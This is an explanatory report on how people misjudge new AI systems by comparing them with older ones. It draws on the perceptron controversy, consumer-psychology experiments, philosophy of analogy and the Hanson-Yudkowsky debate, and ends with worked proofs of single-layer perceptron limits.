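# Misjudging new AI systems by comparing them with older ones

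## What it means to judge a new AI system by an older one

Artificial intelligence (AI) methods have changed several times since the 1950s, and each time people judged the new systems by the ones they already knew. An early example is the perceptron, a unit that weighs its inputs, adds them up and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what single-layer machines built from such units cannot compute. Many readers thought the proofs showed the limits of neural networks in general, including those with several trained layers. The theorems did not cover multilayer networks, which later learned to do what the single-layer machines could not. Papert later described the book in *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert archive, as a weapon against a whole rival school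 of research, one "purporting to prove" its case.

Readers who took that step made the mistake of attributing a feature of an older system to a new one because the two looked alike, without checking that the new one still had whatever produced the feature in the older one. The *older system* is the familiar one, where the comparison starts. The *new system* is the unfamiliar one being judged, and the *inferred claim* is what a person concludes about it because the same is true of the older system.

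A film camera, for example, stops after 24 or 36 pictures because the roll ends. Someone using a digital camera for the first time may wrongly expect it to stop at 36 too, though it has no roll. The same person may expect a shaky hand to blur the picture, and that is right, because a digital sensor, like film, gathers light over a fraction of a second. Both expectations come from the same comparison, so the person can't tell which is right without knowing why film cameras run out and why their pictures blur.

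The error is failing to check whether the comparison holds, so someone can make it and still be right by luck. It can also skew judgments in different directions. Some people have judged today's chatbots as if they were the word predictor on a phone keyboard and inferred that they must be feeble, while others have judged them as if they were the goal-maximising agents of earlier theory and inferred that they must be dangerous.

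### What an AI system consists of

The *architecture* of an AI system is its design, meaning its parts, how they connect and how information passes through them. In a neural network, the parts are simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. A large network has billions of weights, which are set by *training* rather than by hand. A program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

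Architecture and training are therefore separate facts about a system. Engineers can train one copy of a network to sort X-rays and an identical copy to recognise birdsong. Someone who knows only that both are "the same kind of network" doesn't know much about what either can do.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on text to give a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model that has had only this first training is a *base model*. Developers then usually train the same network further, so that it follows instructions, pleases human raters or solves tasks, which is called *post-training*. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 news article on an international review of the field, attributes recent gains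 in ability increasingly to post-training. A person who formed an opinion of language models from a base model and never looked again still has that older system in mind when they hear "language model", although the term also covers post-trained systems.

A *risk assessment* is a judgment of what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is and what people should do about it. The review that heise online described, which more than 100 independent experts guided, is a large example. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, it covers what the most advanced systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work more finely, into tests of the system, an assessment of its safety, forecasts of its downstream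 effects and a separate assessment of the risk that people lose control of it. A bad comparison does the most damage early in an assessment. An assessor who infers from an older system that the new one cannot write working code will not forecast harms that depend on working code, and may see no reason to run the test that would correct the belief.

### Explaining, predicting and dismissing

People compare AI to many older things. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's metaphors for AI, found comparisons to assistants, robots, computers, genies and children. About one in twenty answers likened AI to a library. These people were using their metaphors to explain AI, and hardly any of them would defend the metaphor as a theory. Explaining is the most innocent use of a comparison. The speaker picks out one feature to help the listener begin to understand.

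The metaphor people choose for an AI system affects how they see it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two descriptions of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Calling it a library draws attention to its dependence on what people have already written, while calling it a junior scientist suggests understanding, initiative and a commitment to the norms of scientific work. The paper warns against taking any metaphor as a literal or complete description.

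When used as predictions, the same two comparisons disagree in ways an assessor can test. If GPT-4 is like a library, it should fail on a question that nobody has ever written about. If it is like a junior scientist, it should do passably on some such questions and should report a failed experiment as a failure. When a comparison is used as an explanation, about all one can ask is that it give a feel for the system, which an assessor can't test in this way.

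People also use comparisons to dismiss new systems, usually with the word "just", as in "it's just a library". The speaker means that there is nothing more to find out. The remark implies that the system will never do anything a library could not, but the speaker has seldom stated this prediction in a form that could turn out false. Dismissals are sometimes correct. Plenty of products are an old system under a new name, and an assessor who recognises one can avoid weeks of pointless testing. A dismissal is sound rather than lazy when the speaker can name the feature that the new system shares with the old one and explain why it must share it.

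People often confuse the three uses because the words are the same in each. For example, to explain what "next token" means, a lecturer might tell a class that a language model is a bit like autocomplete. Two years later, one of the students might repeat the comparison in a committee as a reason not to fund a test, even though nobody has argued that it justifies dismissing the model.

### Why people compare, and why they cannot stop

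The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that people learn about a new domain faster when they see that it resembles a familiar one, because they can bring over a large, connected body of knowledge at once instead of learning fact by fact. They first recall a familiar case and match its parts to the parts of the new case. They then fill the gaps. If something in the familiar case is connected to the shared structure but has no counterpart yet in the new case, they project it onto the new case as a candidate inference.

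Gentner stresses that these candidate inferences are not guaranteed to be correct and that people have to evaluate them. The inferences must fit the structure of the comparison, must not contradict what is already known about the new case and, where the reasoner has a goal, should bear on it. The second requirement rules out few false inferences about an unfamiliar AI system, because little is known about the system that they could contradict.

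People also tend to recall cases that share surface features with the new one, even when a case with the same underlying structure would serve them better. In one experiment that Gentner reports, participants had to argue for a course of action in a scenario whose structure matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them recalled the film and used it. When only the structure matched, 30% did. Gentner adds that this habit usually helps in ordinary life, where things that look alike often work alike, and that experts in a field get better at recalling cases by their structure. Relying on surface features suits AI poorly, though, because developers can put almost any system behind the same text box.

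Comparisons are unavoidable when judging a new AI system. A tester must decide what to test first, which takes some expectation about what the system is. The vocabulary is also borrowed, since "network", "memory", "learning" and "agent" all meant something else before they meant parts of software. Shoppers also rely on comparisons when they meet a new kind of product. *Consumers' Response to Really New Products* (Feurer, Hoeffler and colleagues, 2021) reviews 53 papers on products that fit no existing category, and cites work in which consumers first try to categorise the product anyway.

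### The camera that was also a scanner

That literature includes the clearest experiment on how a first comparison affects later judgment. *What Is It?* (Moreau, Markman and Lehmann, 2001) studied the digital camera, which few people had handled in the late 1990s. None of the 40 people in a preliminary test had ever used or seen one. People could also sensibly compare it with two older products, because it takes pictures like a film camera and delivers them to a computer like a scanner.

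The researchers made two advertisements for a fictitious model, the DX-250, with the same product photograph and main text. One announced that it "Works Like A Camera!" and showed a film camera in a thought bubble. The other replaced the camera with a scanner in both the slogan and the bubble. They showed 128 students each advertisement for 45 seconds, half of them starting with the camera version and half with the scanner version. To find out how the students categorized the product, the researchers showed them a floor plan of an electronics shop and asked where they would look for it first. Some students answered after seeing one advertisement and the rest after seeing both.

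After one advertisement, when students had only one comparison to go on, 74% of those who had seen the camera version went to the camera department, against 32% of those who had seen the scanner version. Among students who answered after reading both advertisements, only the order differed, and the first advertisement still had more influence than the more recent one. Of those who had read the camera version first, 59% classed the product as a camera, against 35% of those who had read the scanner version first.

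At the end of the study, all the students looked at three versions of a photograph of a flowering tree and picked the one whose sharpness they would expect from the DX-250. Film cameras had the better reputation for picture quality, and students who classed the product as a camera expected sharper pictures than those who classed it as a computer accessory (1.79 against 1.41 on a scale from 1 to 3, among those who classed it after seeing both advertisements). The two advertisements did not differ on picture quality, so the students had inferred the difference themselves. The researchers assigned the order of the advertisements at random, but each student chose the classification, so the link between classification and expected sharpness is a correlation and weaker evidence than the effect of order.

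Moreau and colleagues explain the result by the gap-filling that Gentner describes. A person who first hears "camera" knows almost nothing about the new product, so they assume that nearly everything they know about film cameras applies to it. When they then hear "scanner", they already think of the product as so much like a film camera that they see few similarities to a scanner.

If that is the mechanism, a limited comparison should do less harm. The second experiment tested this with 83 students, using the same procedure except that each advertisement now named the one thing to carry over. One advertisement said that you can *take* pictures with the DX-250 as you would with a camera, and the other said that you can *process* pictures with it as you would with a scanner.

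| | Experiment 1, classed after one ad | Experiment 1, classed after both | Experiment 2, classed after one ad | Experiment 2, classed after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a camera, camera ad first | 74% | 59% | 66% | 57% |
| Classed as a camera, scanner ad first | 32% | 35% | 25% | 31% |
| Correlation between classification and expected sharpness | .34 | .24 | −.04 | .49 |

The limits had little clear effect on classification. After both advertisements, the figures for the two orders were 57% and 31%. This 26-point gap is not statistically significant, but it is as wide as the significant gap in the first experiment, and the sample was smaller. The researchers concede that it is hard to conclude anything from it.

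The better evidence is in the bottom row. The students who classified the product after one advertisement saw the other before they judged sharpness. If they were still relying on the first comparison, their early classification should predict how sharp they later expected the pictures to be. In the first experiment it did, with a correlation of .34. In the second the correlation fell to −.04, and students expected about the same sharpness whether they had classified the DX-250 as a camera or an accessory. It seems the second comparison had influenced them. With only about forty students behind that figure, the result is encouraging but not settled. Still, the remedy takes only one sentence explaining what the comparison is meant to carry over.

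### When knowing more means learning less

Wood and Lynch (2002), in *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning*, found that expertise can make people more likely to misjudge a new product. They gave some of 188 students a booklet on existing allergy medicines and the others a booklet on tooth whitening. All of them then read about a new allergy medicine, whose instructions only partly matched those of existing products, and took a quiz on how to use it. The analysis left out 65 students who had suffered from allergies.

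When the leaflet said the new allergy medicine had few side effects, like the existing ones, the students who had just learned about allergy medicines did worse on it than the others, scoring 19.1 on average against 20.5. When the leaflet said it had no side effects, a clear signal that this medicine was different, the better-informed students did better, scoring 21.5 against 20.3. The signal made little difference to the other students.

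This pattern could have two causes. Better-informed people might read carefully but later, at the quiz, recall their old knowledge instead of the new. Or they might skim because they assume they know what the leaflet contains. To find out which, Wood and Lynch ran a second study with 147 students, an invented illness ("optic migraine") and a prize draw for good scores. Some students heard about the prize before they read about the new medicine, others only afterwards. Hearing about it afterwards could make students try harder to remember what they had read, but only hearing about it beforehand could make them read more carefully.

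Announcing the prize early helped the better-informed students, who outscored the rest 17.7 to 16.9. When the announcement came late, they scored slightly lower than the rest, 16.5 to 17.1. They improved on the questions about how the new medicine differed from existing ones, where skimming would hurt their scores. A third study used experience instead of the booklet, comparing 59 students with and without real allergies. The allergy sufferers scored 18.2 against 19.4 when the prize was announced late, and 22.3 against 20.2 when it was announced early.

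So the knowledgeable students fell short because they read inattentively, and paying attention fixed this. The shortfalls were small, and in the second and third studies they were not statistically significant on their own. The significant result in those two studies was that the early prize helped the knowledgeable students more than the other students. Experts learned more than anyone else once they had a reason to pay attention, so these studies don't show that experts are worse judges.

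A companion paper by Moreau, Lehmann and Markman appears to conflict with this result. As Feurer and colleagues summarise it, experts were quicker than novices to notice that they did not understand a really new product, and they saw less net benefit in it. Wood and Lynch reconcile the two results by noting that the companion paper measured how well people *thought* they understood, while the quizzes measured what they had learned. An expert who notices the novelty feels confused and keeps reading, while one who misses it thinks they already understand the product and stops.

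### How far this evidence reaches

These studies all tested consumers, nearly all of them students and none of them AI researchers, who judged cameras and medicines in sessions of an hour or less. Someone who assesses AI for a living has weeks instead of 45 seconds, colleagues who object, and usually the system itself to try out. These advantages should weaken a first label. But a researcher may well have built a career on the older system, which could make the label harder to give up, and the students had no such stake in film cameras. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger. Feurer and colleagues say their field has done too little work on products that use AI.

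Two more recent studies address the question more directly, though their findings do not fully agree. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the video had touched on, so viewers had inferred capacities they had not been told about, much as the students inferred the sharpness of a photograph. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, although in a follow-up with 604 people the machine video made viewers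 less willing to accept self-contradictory answers.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 participants read several pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. The wording made no substantial difference to participants' views on jobs, loss of control, responsibility or safety testing. The method could detect a change, since a set of articles warning of AI's dangers did shift opinion. This result may be compatible with that of Chen and colleagues. Hou and colleagues changed the wording and kept the content, whereas Chen and colleagues changed what kind of thing the audience took a language model to be, which is closer to what a comparison with an older system does. This explanation is a guess, because the two teams also measured different beliefs. Neither result comes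 from specialists, and Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited adults without any particular knowledge of AI.

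## Writing the comparison out as an argument

The students who classed the DX-250 as a camera and expected sharper pictures from it probably did not notice that they had inferred anything. A slogan such as "it's just a library" hides an inference in the same way. The first step in assessing a comparison is to write the slogan out as premises and a conclusion. For the library remark about GPT-4, the result is:

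1. GPT-4 resembles a library, because both depend on what people have already written.
2. A library cannot answer a question that nobody has written about.
3. Therefore GPT-4 cannot answer such a question.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. It seems to follow because the reader also assumes that a library fails at new questions *because* it depends on existing writing. That assumption is doubtful, since scholars also depend on existing writing and regularly answer new questions. A library fails because it only stores and returns texts, and nothing in it combines two books into a result that neither contains. So the useful question about GPT-4 is whether it does more with text than store and return it, which a tester can find out.

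### Hesse's two columns

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse devised a table that makes a missing premise easier to spot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it, the older system goes in the left column and the new one in the right, with corresponding features side by side. Some rows record known similarities and others known differences. The remaining rows list features of the older system that the new one may or may not share, and the inferred claim is always one of these.

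The encyclopedia fills in the table with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, have at least one moon, turn on an axis and are subject to gravity. Earth supports life, and the unknown is whether Mars does too.

Hesse distinguished two ways of reading such a table. The rows show how alike the two systems are, while the columns show how the features of a single system depend on one another, which for Hesse meant causal dependence. Reid listed many similarities, but nothing in the Earth column shows that a moon or a daily rotation makes the planet habitable, so the similarities may have no bearing on the conclusion.

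Adding more rows doesn't fix this. The encyclopedia cites an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to think congruent line segments do. A closer match can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it is more like Antarctica now than it was then. But cold hinders life, so life is more likely to have existed on the warmer, ancient Mars.

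### Tying the feature to a cause

The left column therefore needs a link between the shared features and the feature in question. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions, which he restates in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). The argument must say how the shared features are connected to the feature in question in the older system, and no known difference may block the same connection in the new one. In an assessment of AI, this usually means naming a cause of the older system's feature and asking whether that cause could also operate in the new system.

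Hesse had a similar rule, but she applied it to the comparison as a whole. Physicists once understood heat by comparing it with a fluid, and for Hesse the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a difference can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. That seems right, so an assessor should fill in a separate table for each inferred claim instead of asking whether a new system is "really like" the old one overall.

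The cause is not always known, and Bartha also accepts a mathematical proof or a reliable correlation as the link. Nappo (2021), in *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind*, argues that science contains a class of non-causal analogies that both Hesse and Bartha missed. Benjamin Franklin had only a correlation in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so Franklin supposed that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve properties to this one, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made," which is about as much as a comparison without a known cause can justify.

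### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that no list of conditions will separate good comparisons from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he starts from the form in an old logic textbook: one thing has a property, a second thing resembles it in some respect, so the second has the property too. In deductive logic a valid form is valid every time, but this form led people to infer wrongly that the moon's "seas" held water and that Mars had canals.

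Requiring a causal link does not always prevent mistakes. Water waves and sound waves both need a medium to travel through. When nineteenth-century physicists confirmed that light is a wave, they inferred that it needs a medium too, which they called the ether. They had a causal link in the older cases and knew of no difference that would break it, so their argument would apparently have met Bartha's conditions. Physicists abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

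On Norton's account, an inference is supported by a fact about the case. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and saw them grow until they joined it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the morning sun in the same way, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. He relied little on the moon's resemblance to Earth and mainly on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and reaches high places first, which is true of any uneven body. Norton remarks that a head turning in a lamplit room would have served as well as the Earth for comparison, since the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of it.

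So the way to strengthen a comparison is to investigate that fact. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Norton describes how a later textbook by John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the likenesses and differences between the two. The textbook then derived predictions from the model and compared them with measurements, rather than weighing one list against the other. The measurements showed that the comparison was good for one inferred claim and bad for another. The model placed the energy levels of nuclei too far apart, but it did well on nuclear fission. If *Z* is the number of protons in a nucleus and *A* the total number of protons and neutrons, the model implies that a nucleus is stable only while *Z*²/*A* stays below about 42.2. For uranium-238 the figure is 92²/238, or about 35.5, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits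 readily.

Bartha concedes that there is no universal form, but he objects that Norton's account works only when people already know the fact that unites the two systems, and early in an inquiry they often don't. Before anyone understood the light that hydrogen gives off, some physicists supposed that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, and they searched hydrogen's spectrum for whole-number ratios between frequencies. They had no independent evidence for the idea and it proved wrong, but it was sensible to look for those ratios. Bartha adds that he meant his conditions only as fallible guidance.

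Someone who assesses an unfamiliar AI system is usually in the same position as those physicists. Bartha's conditions help at that stage by showing which fact to look for. Norton's point applies at the end, when the assessor has to decide whether to believe the conclusion, because a completed table can't substitute for that fact.

### "So what?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, made a similar complaint about AI in a series of blog posts in November 2008. In one post, on failure by analogy, he imagines an alchemist who coats lead with lemon glaze to make gold, because lemons and gold are both yellow. He was criticizing people who built networks of simulated "neurons" and expected intelligence to appear because brains consist of neurons. He objected that the simulated units barely resemble real neurons, that earthworms have neurons too, and that a machine can share one feature with the brain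 and nothing else.

He proposed testing any argument that sounds fairly good by asking how shocked one could "justifiably be" if its conclusion turned out to be false. Astronomers can predict where Mercury will be on a given date from a theory confirmed to many decimal places, so they could justifiably be very shocked if the planet turned up in the orbit of Mars. Someone who argues that house prices won't fall next year because they haven't fallen in twenty years would have no good reason to be shocked if prices fell.

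In his account, the difference lies in understanding how the thing itself works. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but they could have explained their aircraft to someone who had never seen a bird by saying that the wings push air downwards, which holds the machine up. A simple way to use the test is to ask people to restate their case without mentioning the older system. The library argument then becomes "GPT-4 cannot answer new questions because it only stores and returns text", a claim about GPT-4 that can be checked. If people have no argument left without the older system, their case rested entirely on the comparison.

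Yudkowsky made exceptions for simple cases. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can expect to cross it on another. He thought comparisons fail more often as the things compared become more complicated and less alike.

### Guesses and past cases

Several readers replied that he was asking too much of comparisons, whose main use is to generate guesses. The discovery that meperidine relieves pain supports them. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that the new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. The curled tail was a good reason to run those tests, though it would not by itself have justified giving meperidine to patients.

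Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a more ambitious defence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his exchange with Yudkowsky about how fast a future AI might improve itself. Hanson denied that some features are superficial and others deep. A mask may share a hammer's texture and colours. That similarity is useless for working out how hard the hammer is to carry around, but it is what matters in judging whether the hammer would look good on a wall. He argued that every description leaves something out, and that a description should be judged by whether it keeps what its purpose requires.

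Hanson therefore saw nothing wrong with judging machine minds by past upheavals. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* uses this method, arguing that the switches to farming and to industry each took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double in size, and that another such switch could follow.

Yudkowsky answered by asking where such a grouping comes from. We can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people have, or because a chemical in hemlock stops nerves from controlling muscles. The second reason would hold even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. He thought that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading came close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson replied that his concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had vetted them over decades.

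Hanson seems to be right about the hammer, and his point fits Bartha's conditions well, since which similarities matter depends on the claim being inferred. The argument from vetting is less persuasive, because the vetting was done on human economies and the dispute is about whether a self-improving machine would grow for the same reasons.

Past cases are a better guide the more closely the new case resembles them. In the dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain*, Yudkowsky observes that after watching many people sleep, one can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours. The same evidence is less useful for predicting how long a cat will sleep. A slightly larger version of a familiar chatbot, trained in the same way by the same company, is like the next person, so its predecessors are a good guide to it. A system with a new architecture or a new kind of training may be more like the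 cat. But as one of Hanson's defenders pointed out, people who reason from a detailed causal story about a case are prone to bias and often predict worse than those who simply look at similar cases.

### Thirty years of failure

Another good argument to practise on comes from Yudkowsky's posts. On 17 November 2008 he remarked that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, by which he meant that they had not yet succeeded. He added that he did not think this supported any particular conclusion. He was teasing enthusiasts who held that networks must be the answer because AI based on logic had failed. The argument to practise on is a tempting one that he declined to make: networks have failed for 30 years, so later networks will fail too. Here the older systems are the neural networks built up to 2008, and the new systems are those built since.

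| | Networks up to 2008 | Later networks |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Layers of simple units joined by weights | The same |
| | Training shifts the weights to reduce errors | The same |
| Known differences | Small data sets | Vastly larger data sets |
| | Little computing power | Vastly more computing power |
| | Usually about three layers | Often dozens of layers |
| Unknown in 2008 | No general intelligence after 30 years | Also none? |

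The similarities are important because both columns describe the same basic method. Someone filling in the table in 2008 could not have known how large the differences would become, but could safely have expected faster computers and more data. The table does not give the reason for the failure.

If networks of this sort can't in principle produce general intelligence, larger ones will fail too, but nobody had shown that multilayer networks have this limit. If the earlier failures came from small data sets, weak computers or poor training methods, the inference holds only until those improve. Yudkowsky made the general point in the same post. A computer stops when someone pulls out the power cord, but this doesn't show that the processor was a mistake.

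Thirty years of failure is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If small computers caused the failure, that cause was present in all thirty years, and another year on similar machines would have added almost no evidence. One year with a computer a thousand times as powerful would have been far more informative.

Later results are strong evidence against failure in principle. A few networks already did well on narrow tasks in 2008, and the big successes began about four years later. Today's language models are multilayer networks trained by the same basic method. Their success does not prove that data and computing power were the whole cause, because researchers also improved the architectures and training methods over the same period. This makes no difference to the inference, because all of these causes could change and did.

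### What did Yudkowsky get wrong?

Readers still disagree about whether Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks in the 2008 posts. Those who think he dismissed them point to the posts' scornful tone and to a comment in which he called himself "no fan of neurons". They also cite his list of ways to build an AI without understanding intelligence. He was confident that copying a human brain or repeating evolution would work, but he wasn't confident that running neural networks on powerful computers would.

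His defenders reply that he was attacking only the inference from the brain. A person can believe a conclusion and still think most arguments for it are bad. They note that his favourite example, the aeroplane, flies without being much like a bird, so he can't have thought that a machine must resemble a brain to be intelligent. When enthusiasts marvelled that networks solve problems without anyone knowing how, he replied that such ignorance is bad, but he didn't deny that the networks worked.

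Yudkowsky's critics and defenders both cite a sentence in the posts saying that nobody should build a neural network and "expect it to think" unless it was as similar to human brains as they are to each other. His critics read this as an impossible condition for a thinking network, while his defenders read it as a remark about what people can justifiably expect from resemblance alone.

Writing the claims out separately settles a good part of the dispute. Yudkowsky's objection to the inference from the brain was sound, and the later success of neural networks does not refute it, because they don't work merely because they resemble brains. But he also predicted that nobody would succeed in designing an AI without being able to explain, with no reference to the brain, how it would produce intelligence. That prediction has held up poorly. Engineers trained today's systems without a full account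 of how intelligence arises, and researchers still cannot explain in detail how the trained networks do what they do. A defender can answer that engineers understand more about why training works than critics acknowledge, which is partly true. Still, one critic's counterexample seems apt. The Montgolfier brothers built balloons that flew even though they mistakenly thought smoke provided the lift.

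So a person can be right that a comparison proves nothing and wrong about the system. The fact that brains are intelligent doesn't prove that neural networks will be, but they could be. An assessor who has refuted a bad argument for a capability still has to check whether the system has it.

### A template

The table below lists the entries needed for any comparison, with the two expectations about a digital camera from the start of this report as examples. Filling it in takes a few minutes, and each inferred claim needs its own column.

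| Entry | "It will stop after 36 pictures" | "A shaky hand will blur the picture" |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | Film camera | Film camera |
| New system | Digital camera | Digital camera |
| Known similarities | Lens, shutter | Lens, shutter |
| Known differences | Sensor and memory card, no film | Sensor and memory card, no film |
| Cause in the older system | The roll ends | Film gathers light over a fraction of a second |
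| Evidence for that cause | A fresh roll allows 36 more pictures | A faster shutter reduces the blur |
| Is the cause present in the new system? | No | Yes, the sensor gathers light in the same way |
| The case without the older system | None left | Movement smears the image while the sensor gathers light |
| What would make the inference lapse | It already has | A much shorter exposure |
| Decision | Drop the claim | Keep the claim |

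The row for the cause is the hardest to fill in. If it stays empty, the comparison is a guess, and the assessor should write "unknown" under the decision and choose a test. Dropping a claim doesn't establish its opposite. A digital camera has no film to run out of, but it still stops taking pictures when its memory card is full, and you can't work out how many pictures the card will hold from the length of a roll of film.

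## Checking whether a proven limit covers the new system: the perceptron

The cause is the hardest entry in that template to fill in, but occasionally a mathematical proof provides one. A proof is much stronger evidence than a record of failures, such as the 30 years that Yudkowsky declined to argue from, because it shows that no amount of further trying will succeed. But it applies only to systems that meet its definitions, so when someone cites a proven limit against a new system, the second step is to find those definitions and check whether the new system meets them.

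People often skip this step because they know the theorem only from a one-line summary, such as "neural networks can't compute exclusive-or". The theorem is about a single perceptron, and its proof is short enough that a reader can see where the theorem stops applying.

### Four inequalities

In symbols, a perceptron with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each of them 0 or 1, and a threshold θ outputs 1 if

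*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > θ

and 0 otherwise. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published the design in 1958 with a rule for training it. The rule came with a guarantee, which the web page *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* describes. If some set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, the rule will find such a set in a finite number of steps. The guarantee is no help when no such weights exist.

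Exclusive-or is the smallest task where that happens. Its output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and each possible pair of inputs puts a condition on the weights.

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row. No weights can meet all four conditions, so more training or a faster computer would not help.

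The proof works because the output depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. A second layer removes that restriction. Let unit A output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5 (at least one input is on), and let unit B output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5 (both are on). A third unit reads A and B and outputs 1 if A − B > 0.5. When exactly one input is on, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. When both inputs are on or both are off, A equals B, so the output is 0.

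All of this was already known in 1969. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function of a fixed set of inputs. But nobody had a good way to train such a network, which is a separate problem from whether suitable weights exist.

### How much must each detector see?

Minsky and Papert studied machines more capable than the single unit above. These machines had a layer of fixed detectors between the picture and the perceptron, and each detector could compute any function of the pixels it received. Training changed only the weights on the detectors' outputs. Such a machine can compute exclusive-or if one detector receives both inputs and outputs their product, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ > 0.5 gives the right answer in all four cases.

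So Minsky and Papert asked how many pixels a detector has to read. They called a yes-or-no question about a picture a *predicate*. Its *order* is the smallest *k* for which a machine of this kind can compute the predicate using detectors that each read at most *k* pixels. Exclusive-or has order 2. Convexity, meaning that a figure has no dents or holes, has order 3. The machine needs one detector for each pair of pixels and the pixel midway between them. A detector fires when its two end pixels are black and its middle pixel is white, and the machine outputs yes if no detector fires.

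Parity, the question of whether the number of black pixels is odd, is much worse. Its order equals the number of pixels, so some detector has to depend on the entire picture. Suppose a machine computes parity. The answer depends only on how many pixels are black, so the machine's weighted sum, averaged over every rearrangement of the pixels, still falls on the correct side of the threshold. If no detector depends on more than *k* pixels, this average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of black pixels. It has to be above the threshold for odd numbers and not above it for even ones, so in a picture of *n* pixels it crosses the threshold *n* times as the number of black pixels goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

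Connectedness is the question of whether all the black pixels form one piece, and its order grows without limit as the picture gets larger. If each detector sees only a small patch, the four inequalities are enough to show that the machine fails. A figure of three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to the upper one, has two pieces because the lower line is separate. Moving either stroke down to join the middle and lower lines connects the whole figure. Moving both down leaves two pieces again, because the upper line is now separate. If no detector sees both ends, moving the left stroke changes the weighted sum by one fixed amount and moving the right stroke changes it by another. Each change alone would have to lift the sum over the threshold, while the two together would have to leave it below, which is impossible for the same reason as before.

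These results showed which tasks are easy for perceptrons and which are hard. In the 1988 essay on the Daily Papert archive, Papert points out that a small perceptron easily tells triangles from squares, and that more than half of the book, subtitled *An Introduction to Computational Geometry*, reports things perceptrons *can* do.

### What the book proved and what it guessed

These theorems all assume that training changes only one layer and that each detector covers only a limited part of the input, so they don't apply to a network with two trained layers. Such a network can compute parity by extending the trick with A and B. With *n* middle units, unit *j* can output 1 if at least *j* inputs are on, and the last unit can alternately add and subtract these outputs in order. The result is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are.

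Minsky and Papert's theorems were about networks with one trained layer. They discussed networks with many layers only briefly, near the end of the book. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's attractive features, such as its training guarantee, would carry over, and they expected the extension to be "sterile". They described this as an intuitive judgment and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

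The guess deserved less trust than readers gave it. In the Daily Papert essay, Papert recalls that he and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years and should have had excellent intuitions about them, yet they sometimes struggled for years to prove an intuition or discover that it was seriously flawed. They knew multilayer networks less well and had not tested their intuitions about them in this way.

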